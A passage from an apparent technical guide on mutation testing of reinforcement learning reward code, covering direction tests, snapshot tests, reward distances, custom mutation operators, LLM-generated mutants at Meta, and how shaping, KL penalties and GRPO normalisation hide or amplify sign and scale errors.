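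The first test also needs a generator that puts cars on both sides of the obstacle. The paper's generator for a different braking test draws positions between 0 and 10. With that range, almost no car would crash, so even the +100 mutant would survive. The researchers name missing extreme values as a common reason mutants survived in their experiment.

### One training step in the right direction

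Every test so far stops at the reward function's output. A sign can still go wrong between two functions that are each correct, as in this pair:

```
def length_penalty(words):
    return -0.001 * words                  # returns a negative number

def total(score, words):
    return score - length_penalty(words)   # expects a positive number
```

A test of `length_penalty` gets −0.3 for 300 words, as its programmer intended. A test of `total`, which subtracts the penalty, also passes because it substitutes a penalty of 0.3. Together, the functions add 0.3 points to the score of a 300-word answer instead of subtracting them. An ordering test on `total` would catch this error, but similar mismatches between functions can occur later in the pipeline. Knox and colleagues note that control engineers write costs, which they minimise, where reinforcement learning researchers write rewards. Someone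 who borrows a cost function has to multiply it by −1 exactly once before it reaches an optimiser that maximises reward. The optimiser usually minimises a loss, which adds another change of sign.

A direction test covers the whole path, from raw score to weight update. The engineer picks a prompt with one clearly better and one clearly worse response, lets the real code score both and take a single optimiser step, and checks which response became more likely:

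```
before = logp(better) - logp(worse)
train_one_step(prompt, [better, worse])
after = logp(better) - logp(worse)
assert after > before
```

Suppose a policy has only two possible responses and gives the better one a probability of σ(z). At the start z = 0, so both responses have a probability of 0.5. The better response earns a reward of 1 and the other earns −1. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to z is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so a gradient ascent step of size 1 moves z to 0.5 and raises the better response's probability to 0.62. One wrong sign anywhere between the reward and the update would lower it to 0.38 instead.

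For a real language model, the test should check the difference in log-probability, as the code above does, and not the better response's probability alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* and simple policy-gradient methods both push that difference, m, upwards. If the two responses have equal length and there is no other term in the loss, a small step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by η·c·∇m, where η is the step size and c is positive when the signs are right. The difference then changes by about

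η·c·‖∇m‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so m rises with correct code and falls if c has the wrong sign. (If the gradient is zero, m does not move and the test fails, as it should.)

The better response's own probability is not guaranteed to rise. The step also lowers the worse response's probability, which can lower the better one's too if the two share many words. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found such drops even when the model trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the chosen and rejected responses as an important cause, so a direction test should use two very different responses. It should also train on one pair at a time. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one step on a single pair raised the preferred response's probability and lowered the other's,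 but that with many pairs the gradients interfered with one another.

Reinforcement learning code normally samples its own responses, so the result of a direction test would vary from run to run. Varshosaz and colleagues write that when a test depends on sampling, a strict threshold sometimes fails correct code, while a loose one lets more faults through. The engineer can avoid this by replacing the sampler with one that always returns the two chosen responses.

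The test misses two wrong signs on the path that cancel, and a reward ten times too large, because the weights still move in the right direction. It also misses a flipped KL penalty if the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, because the penalty is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero. To check the penalty, the engineer can first move the policy away from the reference, give both responses equal reward, and check that the next step moves the policy back toward the reference. For example, if the reference gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.8, the step should lower the policy's probability.

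Tests of training code don't always check whether the model learns in the right direction. The basic training test in a 2025 version of Hugging Face's code for GRPO trains a tiny model, then checks that a loss exists and that every weight has changed. The test would still pass with a negated reward, because that changes the weights too. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of an open training library, includes an exercise that does check direction. Its simplest exercise for language models gives a reward of 1 when the answer contains a fixed digit and −1 when it does not, so if the policy learns to avoid the digit, the training code has a wrong sign. But the exercise uses its own reward, so it doesn't test the project's reward function. A direction test has to call the same reward function as the planned run.

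### Stored outputs that preserve a bug

Snapshot tests are the easiest to write. A tool runs the program and stores the output, and the test fails if a later version returns anything else. If the reward already has the wrong sign, the tool stores the wrong number as the right answer. The test then fails when someone fixes the sign, like the hurried engineer's test that required 6.

Language models that write tests can produce the same result on a larger scale. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that accepting tests because they pass on reference code assumes that the reference code meets its requirements. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write test suites and scores each suite by

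0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference code) + 0.8 × (mutation score)

That is reasonable when the reference code is right. If the code contains a flipped sign, a test with the correct value fails and lowers the first part of the score, while a test that copies the faulty value passes. An engineer who asks a model for reward tests would do better to describe good and bad behaviour to it and withhold the code.

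The same paper gives no credit for running more lines of code, because such credit would encourage assertions like `f(x) is not None`. That assertion runs the line containing the sign but passes whether the sign is right or wrong.

Snapshots are useful during refactoring once other tests have established that the reward is right, because they detect any change in behaviour. The GPT-2 signs flipped during a refactoring, and a snapshot of the optimiser's reward from the day before would probably have exposed the change.

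### Measuring the distance to a trusted reward

Sometimes a team has a second reward function that it trusts, such as the version from a successful earlier run or an independent rewrite. Comparing raw outputs is too strict, because two rewards can differ in their numbers and still favour the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that allows for this and needs no training run. It first removes potential shaping, a kind of bonus for intermediate progress that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Then it calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many transitions (a transition is a state, an action and the next state) and converts it into a distance:

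D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in environments not used to learn that reward.

The table shows what EPIC would return for typical faults in a reward with a main term and a penalty. It assumes that the two terms vary independently and that shaping has no effect.

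| Fault | Size of penalty's variation relative to main term | Distance from correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reward negated | Any | 1 |
| Whole reward ten times too large | Any | 0 |
| Penalty's sign flipped | Equal | 0.71 |
| Penalty's sign flipped | One tenth | 0.10 |
| Penalty ten times too large | One tenth | 0.34 |

A team that accepted any distance below 0.2 would miss the flipped sign on the small penalty. The zero in the second row can also mislead, because multiplying the whole reward by ten doesn't change the best policy when the reward is the only objective, but in language model training it has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth.

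Later papers address other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This problem matters less for a hand-written reward formula. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the approach to samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

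*STARC* (2023) raises a more basic problem by proving that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance does not guarantee similar results from training. In an invented example, one function gives 1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, and the other does the reverse. After every action, both also add 1,000 or −1,000 depending on a fair coin toss, which the next state records. These additions average out to zero, so they give no policy an advantage, but they dominate the correlation between the two functions. The distance is therefore about 0.001, although the two functions train a policy in opposite directions. *STARC* proposes distances that avoid this problem, but an ordering test that averages over the coin tosses would also tell the two functions apart.

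## Making mutants of reward code and running them

Once reward code has tests, adding faults to it is mostly mechanical. An engineer identifies the files that can change the reward, chooses which kinds of fault to add, and runs the tests on each mutant. Python tools automate these steps for ordinary code, but their standard faults leave out several ways of inverting a reward, so the engineer has to add those.

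### Finding the code that can change the reward

The reward path is everything that a score passes through between the raw data and the optimiser. An engineer can trace it backwards from the loss by checking where each value came from. In a language model project, it usually includes the KL penalty, any clipping or normalisation, the reward function, the grader or reward model that it calls, and the code that reads the dataset's fields. Configuration files are also part of the path if they hold weights. Logging code isn't, and mutating it would only add running time and irrelevant surviving mutants.

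Part of the path may be in an installed library, as it was with the TRL and DeepSpeed bugs. Mutating a whole library would take a long time, but an engineer can insert a fault where the project's code calls the library, for example by negating the reward just before passing it in.

mutmut, a mutation testing tool for Python, takes a list of files in its `only_mutate` setting. Two of its habits can hide reward faults. Version 3 changes only code inside functions, so it never touches a weight at the top of a file, such as `LENGTH_WEIGHT = 0.001`. It also remembers earlier results and retests only the functions whose source has changed. If someone edits a weight in a settings file, mutmut prints a warning and keeps the old results, unless the engineer has set `on_dependency_change` to `rerun`.

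### An operator for each kind of fault

Swapping plus and minus is a standard mutation operator. *Mutation Operators*, from the documentation of the Python tool irradiate, compares the operators of a dozen mutation testing tools, and all the Python ones can make this swap. Poodle, a Python tool not in that comparison, can also make it, except on its lowest setting, which changes plus to times and minus to divide.

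The tools can also change a minus sign in front of a single value. Cosmic Ray's *cosmic_ray package* lists an operator that turns this minus into a plus, which would imitate the missing minus sign in a Bradley–Terry loss. But none of these tools adds a minus sign in front of an expression, the simplest way to invert a whole reward. Some tools for other languages come closer by negating constants. go-mutesting's *Mutators* describes an operator that does this for decimal constants in Go, and irradiate notes that some Java tools negate constants too. Tools for JavaScript, Scala and C# can also swap `max` and `min`, but the Python tools cannot.

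Python mutation tools change constants, but seldom by a factor of ten. For example, irradiate adds 1 to every number, so a weight of 0.2 becomes 1.2 and one of 0.001 becomes 1.001. Poodle halves and doubles decimals, which is more like tuning than a typing error.

Faults in field names need a custom operator. Mutation tools typically change a string by adding characters to it, so `row["chosen"]` becomes `row["XXchosenXX"]`. The program then stops because no such field exists, and any test that runs the line kills the mutant. The dangerous mistake is `row["rejected"]`, because that field exists and contains a well-formed answer, so the program keeps running. Several tools already swap `True` and `False` in flags such as `lower_is_better=False`, but only in Python code. They don't mutate a flag or the sign of a weight in a settings file.

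The table shows which operators imitate the recorded kinds of fault and two others that are easy to make in reward code.

| Fault | Mutation operator | Example | Support in the Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward negated | Put a minus in front of the returned value | `return r` to `return -r` | None |
| One term negated | Swap plus and minus | `- 0.2 * v` to `+ 0.2 * v` | All |
| Two flips that mask each other | Apply two sign changes together | `-(-c - penalty)` for `c - penalty` | MutPy can combine faults, but cannot insert these signs |
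| Wrong scale | Multiply or divide a weight by ten | `0.2` to `2` or `0.02` | Other changes of size only |
| Swapped fields | Exchange two field names | `chosen, rejected` to `rejected, chosen` | None |
| Score direction misread | Reverse the flag | `lower_is_better=False` to `True` | Several, if the flag is in Python code |
| One slice of the data inverted | Negate the reward under a condition | `r` to `-r if toxic else r` | None |
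| Limit turned round | Swap `max` and `min` | `max(0, x)` to `min(0, x)` | None |
| Comparison reversed | Replace a comparison with its opposite | `error <= 2` to `error > 2` | Poodle and Cosmic Ray |

MutPy is an older Python tool that can put several faults into one mutant.

### Adding the missing faults and running the tests

Cosmic Ray's *Mutation Operators* explains how to write a new operator. It is a small Python class with one method that finds the places to change and another that makes the change. This is worth the effort for an operator that a team will use across many reward functions. For a few dozen faults in one project, a list of text replacements is simpler, and it works on settings files as well:

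```
for path, old, new in FAULTS:
    text = path.read_text()
    assert text.count(old) == 1        # the fault must land in one known place
    path.write_text(text.replace(old, new))
    try:
        code = subprocess.run(
            ["python", "-B", "-m", "pytest", "-q", "tests/reward"]).returncode
    finally:
        path.write_text(text)          # always restore the original
    print({0: "SURVIVED", 1: "killed"}.get(code, "check by hand"), old, "->", new)
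```

One entry in `FAULTS` might change `length_weight: 0.001` to `length_weight: -0.001` in a settings file. Another might swap the two fields in `row["chosen"], row["rejected"]`.

The `-B` option stops Python from saving compiled code, which matters more for sign errors than for most faults. Python normally reuses saved compiled code if the source file's size and its modification time in whole seconds haven't changed. Replacing a minus with a plus leaves the size unchanged, so if the tests finish within a second, Python can keep running the previous mutant after the script has restored the original.

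Before adding any mutants, the engineer runs the tests several times on the unchanged project. A test that occasionally fails for no reason will sometimes appear to kill a mutant it cannot detect. Cosmic Ray's *cosmic_ray.operators package* includes an operator for this purpose that makes no change to the code.

The script counts a mutant as killed whether a test found a wrong number or the program crashed, but a crash would have stopped a real training run too. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) train language models to write tests that reject faulty code, and give credit only when an assertion (the line of a test that compares the result with the expected one) fails. The same rule suits rewards, since the faults that matter here are the ones that don't cause a crash.

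The run outputs a list of surviving mutants. For each one, the engineer needs the file, the line and the exact change. mutmut shows these in a terminal-based browser, where the engineer can press one key to rerun a mutant after writing a new test for it.

### Eight mutants and six tests

Consider a reward for a language model that answers questions:

r = c − 0.2v − 0.001·max(0, n − 500)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, v is 1 if the answer breaks the required format, and n is its length in tokens. The first 500 tokens carry no penalty, and each further token lowers the reward by 0.001.

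The engineer starts with two exact-value tests on 300-token answers that are clean, meaning they keep to the format. The correct one should score 1 and the wrong one 0. The next two tests compare correct answers. A clean answer must beat one that breaks the format when both are 300 tokens long, and a clean answer of 300 tokens must beat a clean one of 700. The last two tests cover trade-offs. A correct answer must beat a clean, wrong one of 300 tokens even if the correct answer breaks the format, or if it is clean but 700 tokens long.

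The original passes all six. The table shows what happens to eight mutants, with the numbers behind some of the failures.

| Mutant | Exact values | Simple orderings | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward negated | Fails (−1, should be 1) | Fails | Fails |
| c negated | Fails (−1, should be 1) | Passes | Fails |
| Format term added | Passes | Fails (clean 1, violating 1.2) | Passes |
| Length term added | Passes | Fails (short 1, long 1.2) | Passes |
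| 0.2 becomes 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails (correct −1, wrong 0) |
| 0.001 becomes 0.01 | Passes | Passes | Fails (correct −1, wrong 0) |
| `max` becomes `min` | Fails (1.2, should be 1) | Passes | Passes |
| n − 500 becomes n + 500 | Fails (0.2, should be 1) | Passes | Passes |

The exact-value tests kill four of the eight mutants. Adding the simple orderings kills two more, and adding the trade-offs kills the last two. As with the programming reward in the previous section, the simple orderings catch reversed penalties and the trade-offs catch penalties that are too large.

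The last two mutants would survive if the engineer stopped checking exact values and kept the other four tests. With `min`, the reward adds a bonus for each token by which an answer falls short of 500 and doesn't penalize longer answers. With `n + 500`, it penalizes every token. In both cases the 300-token answer still scores higher than the 700-token one. A test that requires correct, clean answers of 100 and 300 tokens to score the same would kill both mutants, because each gives the shorter answer 0.2 points more.

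A score of 100% here also depends on which mutants the engineer made. All the scale errors in the table enlarge a weight. If 0.2 became 0.02, or 0.001 became 0.0001, all six tests would still pass. To write tests that kill these mutants, the designers have to decide how much the smaller terms should matter. Suppose they want a clean answer of 600 tokens to beat one of 300 tokens that breaks the format. The scores are 0.9 and 0.8 with the intended weights, but 0.9 and 0.98 with a format penalty of 0.02, so the test fails. Suppose they also want the 300-token answer with the format error to beat a clean one of 900 tokens. Those scores are 0.8 and 0.6 with the intended weights, but 0.8 and 0.96 with the smaller length penalty, so that test fails too.

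Standard Python tools would make only three of the eight mutants: the two reversed penalties and n + 500. They would change the two weights by other amounts and would not negate the whole reward, negate c or swap `max` for `min`. They would also make many mutants unrelated to direction. According to irradiate, Cosmic Ray tries all 11 alternatives for each arithmetic or bitwise operator. The formula has five such operators (three minus signs and two multiplications), which gives 55 mutants, and only three of them turn a minus into a plus. Some of the others crash at once, for instance by dividing by `max(0, n - 500)` when n is 300. A team could kill most of the 55 and still miss a reversed penalty, so it should calculate the mutation score for sign errors separately.

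### Two faults at once

A higher-order mutant contains two or more faults. Engineers usually skip these mutants because of the coupling effect, but pairs of sign errors are worth planting because the two errors can cancel each other exactly.

Suppose the engineer negates the whole reward above and also negates c. The two signs in front of c cancel, which leaves

r = c + 0.2v + 0.001·max(0, n − 500)

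Either fault alone makes the code fail the first exact-value test, with a score of −1. With both faults, the code passes both exact-value tests even though it now rewards format errors and long answers, and only the simple ordering tests kill the pair.

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) name such relationships in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*. A higher-order mutant is coupled if at least one of the tests that kill it also kills one of its components. It is subsuming if fewer tests kill it than kill at least one of its components. The pair above is both, because five of the six tests kill at least one component and only two kill the combination. Subsuming mutants are useful because they are harder to detect than their components.

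Their own reward operators include adding random noise to the reward and putting rewards in the wrong order, but none flips a sign. They also judge each fault by training groups of agents with and without it and comparing the results statistically. This takes far more computation per mutant than killing one with an ordinary test.

Pairs are harder to notice when the two signs are in different functions. Consider the last two steps of a training program:

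```
objective = reward - beta * kl
loss = -objective
```

The reward, the KL term and the loss each have a sign that must be right. The table shows the results of running two tests from the previous section on every combination of sign flips. The first is the direction test, with a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model, and the second is the test of the KL penalty (the KL test).

| Signs reversed | Loss that the optimiser lowers | Direction test | KL test |
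|---|---|---|---|
| None | −r + β·KL | Passes | Passes |
| Reward | r + β·KL | Fails | Passes |
| KL term | −r − β·KL | Passes | Fails |
| Loss | r − β·KL | Fails | Fails |
| Reward and KL term | r − β·KL | Fails | Fails |
| Reward and loss | −r − β·KL | Passes | Fails |
| KL term and loss | r + β·KL | Fails | Passes |
| All three | −r + β·KL | Passes | Passes |

The direction test alone would kill the reward flip and the loss flip separately, but a mutant with both flips would survive. Training would then raise the reward as intended while also rewarding the policy for drifting from the reference model. Flipping the KL term and the loss produces the same objective as the double flip in the GPT-2 run. Flipping the reward, the KL term and the loss together gives correct training, so no test of the whole path should fail.

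Pairs of sign changes are few enough to justify their own operator. A project with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs of faults, but if ten of those faults are sign changes, they form only 45 pairs. An engineer can add those 45 to the script by letting each entry hold two replacements.

### How long a run takes

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran mutmut on two collections of short Python exercises and measured about 2.4 seconds per mutant. At that speed, running 60 mutants of a reward function and 45 sign pairs would take about four minutes.

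Reward code may take longer to test because its tests often load a large library such as PyTorch. If each mutant takes 15 seconds, the same 105 mutants need about 26 minutes on one processor. None of this requires a training run, since the direction test takes only one optimiser step and can use a tiny model. Even 26 minutes is negligible beside a training run of 10,000 GPU hours, so a team can repeat the process whenever the reward code changes.

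mutmut saves time by loading the tests once and then copying the running process for each mutant. Its documentation warns that this can go wrong with PyTorch or with an open connection to a graphics processor, because the copies may hang, crash or report nonsense. An alternative setting called `forkserver` starts every copy from a clean process. A mutant can also get stuck in an endless loop, and by default mutmut waits 15 times the normal test time plus 15 seconds before stopping it. For a two-second test suite, that is 45 seconds.

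### Mutants and tests from language models

Fixed rules swap symbols well but cannot easily imitate a mistake like the one in the toxicity exercise, where the code read the wrong label for one class of text. A language model can write such a fault from a description. The largest published example of this approach is Meta's ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), which was used to protect the privacy features of the company's apps. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the system.

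ACH starts from a written concern and the code change behind a past bug. It gives a language model both, along with a piece of the program and its existing tests, and prompts it to write a version with a typical bug that violates privacy in a similar way. ACH keeps the mutant only if the program still builds and the existing tests still pass, so every mutant it keeps is a survivor. It then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant and the original always behave identically, and drops the mutant if they do. Next, it prompts the model to write new tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs these tests and keeps the ones that do, which engineers then review. It uses Llama 3.1 70B for all three prompts.

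Between late October and the end of December 2024, Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of program code) across seven platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram. The table shows what happened to the mutants at each stage of the system.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants that the model wrote | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants that the model judged to behave differently from the original | 4,660 |
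| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

ACH therefore produced a killing test for only about one in eight of the mutants it tried to kill, or about 15% after allowing for mutants that the model wrongly judged to be different from the original. Many of the discarded mutants were not faults. A quarter of the 9,095 were identical to the original, and in some others the model had only added a comment announcing a bug.

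Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 73%. They judged only 36% of the rated tests to be definitely or possibly related to privacy, so most of the accepted tests were probably useful for other reasons, such as covering an edge case.

ACH found gaps that coverage measures miss. Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage. An older Meta tool that writes tests to raise coverage had produced tests for 32% of the classes, against 5% for ACH, but those tests killed only 2.4% of the mutants. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that each ACH test comes with proof that it can catch a fault that no existing test catches.

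The first half of this design would suit rewards well, since the past bug could be a sign error from the team's history and the concern could be a sentence such as "worse answers must never score higher than better ones". The second half needs more care because ACH's third prompt describes the original code as correct, and ACH rejects any test that fails on that code. ACH can therefore preserve an existing sign error, as a snapshot test can, so a person should still decide the expected order of the answers.

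Meta's later work comes closer to catching new bugs. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generate tests when an engineer submits a code change, and look for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. In their most productive method, a model describes what the change is meant to do and how it could go wrong. It then makes mutants of the old version with those faults, writes tests that kill them, and runs the tests on the new version. This method found a difference in behaviour for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% for ACH tests written without seeing the change.

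Most differences are intentional, so Becker and colleagues first asked the engineers whether they expected the new behaviour. They sent 41 such questions, and the engineers confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. One of their rules treats any change in behaviour as suspicious if the engineer only meant to reorganise the code. A sign flip during refactoring, as in the GPT-2 run, is such a change. The method cannot help with a new reward function because there is no old version to compare it with.

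It also helps to show the model the tests that its mutant must pass. Kiele and colleagues gave language models short programs with a few basic tests and asked for a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They used a much larger test suite to check that the bug was real. On one set of 164 problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 88% of the time when it could see the tests and 12% when it could not. Only 4% of the mutants from mutmut met the same standard. A smaller OpenAI model took about 37 seconds per confirmed bug. Mutmut took 54 because it spent most of that time on mutants that crashed or failed the basic tests.

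Such a model could examine the six tests above and suggest a mutant that shrinks the format penalty to 0.02. But its mutants are poorly suited to a mutation score, because it generates them to survive those tests. It makes sense to base the score on a fixed list of sign, scale and data faults, and to use a language model to look for faults that the list omits.

Tests written by a language model need checking in the same way. Mohsin and colleagues trained a coding model partly by rewarding it for tests that reject faulty repairs to a program. Of the repairs its tests accepted, 27% were correct before training and 42% afterwards, so more than half were still wrong.

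They also give a formula for how much a clean result proves. If someone draws M mutants independently from the same source and a fixed set of tests kills them all, then with 95% confidence the share of such mutants that would survive is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/M)

That limit is 31% for eight mutants and 4.9% for 60. It applies only to faults that the same source tends to produce, so if a model never generates a mutant that swaps two field names, the results don't show whether the tests would detect that swap.

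## Judging the mutants that survive

If a mutant passes every test, either a test is missing or the change is harmless. In ordinary software, a change is harmless if the output stays the same for every input. That standard is too strict for a reward function, because training on different rewards can produce the same policy. For example, doubling every reward changes almost every output but may not change the policy. Whether it does depends on the training method, so an engineer cannot judge a surviving mutant from the reward code alone.

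### Changes that leave the best policy alone

The simplest case is plain reinforcement learning, which maximises expected return with no KL penalty or normalisation. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every policy's expected return by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same, while multiplying by −1 reverses it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, the bonus for intermediate progress mentioned earlier, is harmless too. Programmers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. For a move from s to s′ they add this to the reward:

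F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent collects a bonus for moving towards the goal, but loses the same amount if it moves back. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) uses a row of states leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each step subtracts one point, there is no discounting, and the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The table shows the agent's reward for stepping from the first state to the second and back.

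| Shaping term | Step forward | Step back | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), correct | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Whole term negated | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Inner minus becomes plus | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Negative values cut to zero | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the rewards around a loop add up to a positive number, the agent can repeat the loop forever and earn more than the goal is worth. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment that had the fault in the last row. It rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

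Negating the whole shaping term, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), leaves the best policy unchanged even though it looks like a classic sign error, because −F is the correct shaping term for the potential −Φ. Changing only the minus inside F to a plus can change the best policy. A mutation tool could make both mutants from the same line of code, but only the second calls for a test of the final behaviour.

Shaping also has to end properly. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that over an episode of N steps almost all the shaping terms cancel:

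shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can affect which state an episode ends in but not which it starts in, so the code must set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10. Without this reset, with γ = 0.99 and a starting potential of zero, the state with no reward scores 990 and the one with a reward of 100 scores 109.9. A mutant that removes the reset can therefore make the agent prefer the worse state. Thomas and colleagues found this same fault, a non-zero final potential, in their survey.

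Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for delivering a parcel. It can deliver in 5 steps, or wander without delivering until the episode ends at 20 steps. A mutant turns the −1 per step into +1, which adds 2 to the reward at every step.

| Length of episode | Reward per step | Deliver in 5 steps | Wander |
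|---|---|---|---|
| Ends on delivery | −1 | **5** | −20 |
| Ends on delivery | +1 | 15 | **20** |
| Always 20 steps | −1 | **−10** | −20 |
| Always 20 steps | +1 | **30** | 20 |

If delivery ends the episode, a robot trained with the mutant learns to wander. If the robot always stays for all 20 steps, the mutant adds 40 points to both plans, so their ranking stays the same. For a language model that gets one reward per response, adding a constant is safe. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy the same. Adding a constant per token is not safe, because it increases the total reward more for longer responses.

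Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping can spoil the best policy in some environment. In a particular environment, though, more changes can be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen and any change that averages out over the random results of an action. An engineer who relies on one of these has to be sure how the environment behaves.

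When results are uncertain, a mutant can keep every outcome in the right order and still change the best policy. If a car earns 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash, and crashes on 5% of trips, driving is worth 4.5 on average. A mutant that changes −100 to −1,000 keeps the order but makes driving worth −40.5, so the best policy is to stay parked.

### A KL penalty makes the scale matter

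With a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by ten acts like cutting the penalty to a tenth, as noted earlier. The reason is that the policy that maximises E[r] − β·KL gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref·exp(r/β)

and this depends on the reward only through the ratio r/β. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of +1 and −1, and let β be 0.5. The better response gets a probability of σ((1 − (−1))/0.5) = σ(4), or 0.98. If a mutant divides the rewards by ten, this falls to σ(0.4), or 0.60, and the best policy has learned very little. If a mutant negates the rewards, it falls to 0.02. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves it at 0.98, because the constant cancels.

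Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies trained with an entropy bonus, a reward for staying random. Shaping the reward doesn't change these policies, but scaling it does.

The formula also lets a team preview a scaling mutant without training on it, if the team has a policy from an earlier, correct run. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use an approximation that mixes the scores (logits) that two models give each possible next token. If a mutant multiplies the reward by λ, the new policy's logits are about

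λ × (trained policy's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits)

In the example above, the trained policy's logits for the two responses differ by 4 and the reference model's by 0. Mixing them with λ = 0.1 gives a difference of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60, as before. Lee and colleagues apply the approximation to small changes in β, so it is only a rough guide for a tenfold error on long texts.

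Training code that adjusts β to hold the KL near a target would hide the scaling error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often make this adjustment during training. If the rewards are ten times too small, the policy stays too close to the reference, so the code lowers β. In the two-response example, the probability returns to 0.98 once β reaches 0.05. The adjustment cannot repair a negated reward, because the policies with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 are equally far from the reference and the KL looks right in both runs.

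### Group normalisation erases some errors and enlarges others

GRPO can erase a scaling error completely. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly the update promotes or discourages that response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For rewards of (1, 0, 0, 1), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, −1, 1). For (10, 0, 0, 10), both are 5 and the advantages are the same. For (−1, 0, 0, −1), the advantages are (−1, 1, 1, −1), so the sign error reverses every advantage without changing its size.

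Faults in a single term also survive. The table applies the formula to a group of four answers. It uses the reward from the previous section without the length penalty, r = c − 0.2v, where c marks a correct answer and v marks a broken format.

| Reward function | Correct, clean | Correct, broken format | Wrong, clean | Wrong, broken format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.18 | 0.78 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
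| Whole reward ten times too large | 1.18 | 0.78 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
| Whole reward negated | −1.18 | −0.78 | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 becomes 2 | 1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 becomes 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| Format term added | 0.78 | 1.18 | −1.18 | −0.78 |

With a weight of 2, training discourages a correct answer in the wrong format and promotes a wrong answer in the right one.

Small groups preserve less information. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that only the order of the rewards matters in a group of two, so a wrong weight has no effect on a pair unless it reverses the pair's order. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat this loss of information as a defect, because rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce the same update even when the 2 stands for meeting two goals.

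Normalisation can also enlarge a small fault. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and two of them break the format. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A format weight of 0.002 would give the same advantages. If the format term has the wrong sign, the update promotes the two badly formatted answers as strongly as it would promote correct answers over wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate from recorded success rates on about 215,000 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. With correctness as the only reward, these groups produce no update. Once a format term is added, it alone decides the update in any of these groups where the format varies. A small weight is therefore a poor reason to ignore a surviving sign error under GRPO.

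The details of the normalisation can change the verdict on a scaling mutant:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives questions the wrong weights according to their difficulty, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. Rewards of (10, 0, 0, 10) then give advantages of ±5 instead of ±0.5. In TRL, a single setting, `scale_rewards=False`, makes this change.
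- **A standard deviation taken over the whole batch.** Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* offers this as another setting. It still erases an error that multiplies every reward by ten. But if a mutant enlarges only the rewards for maths prompts, those prompts get advantages ten times larger than they should relative to the rest of the batch. Ordinary GRPO would erase this error too, because it normalises each prompt's group separately.
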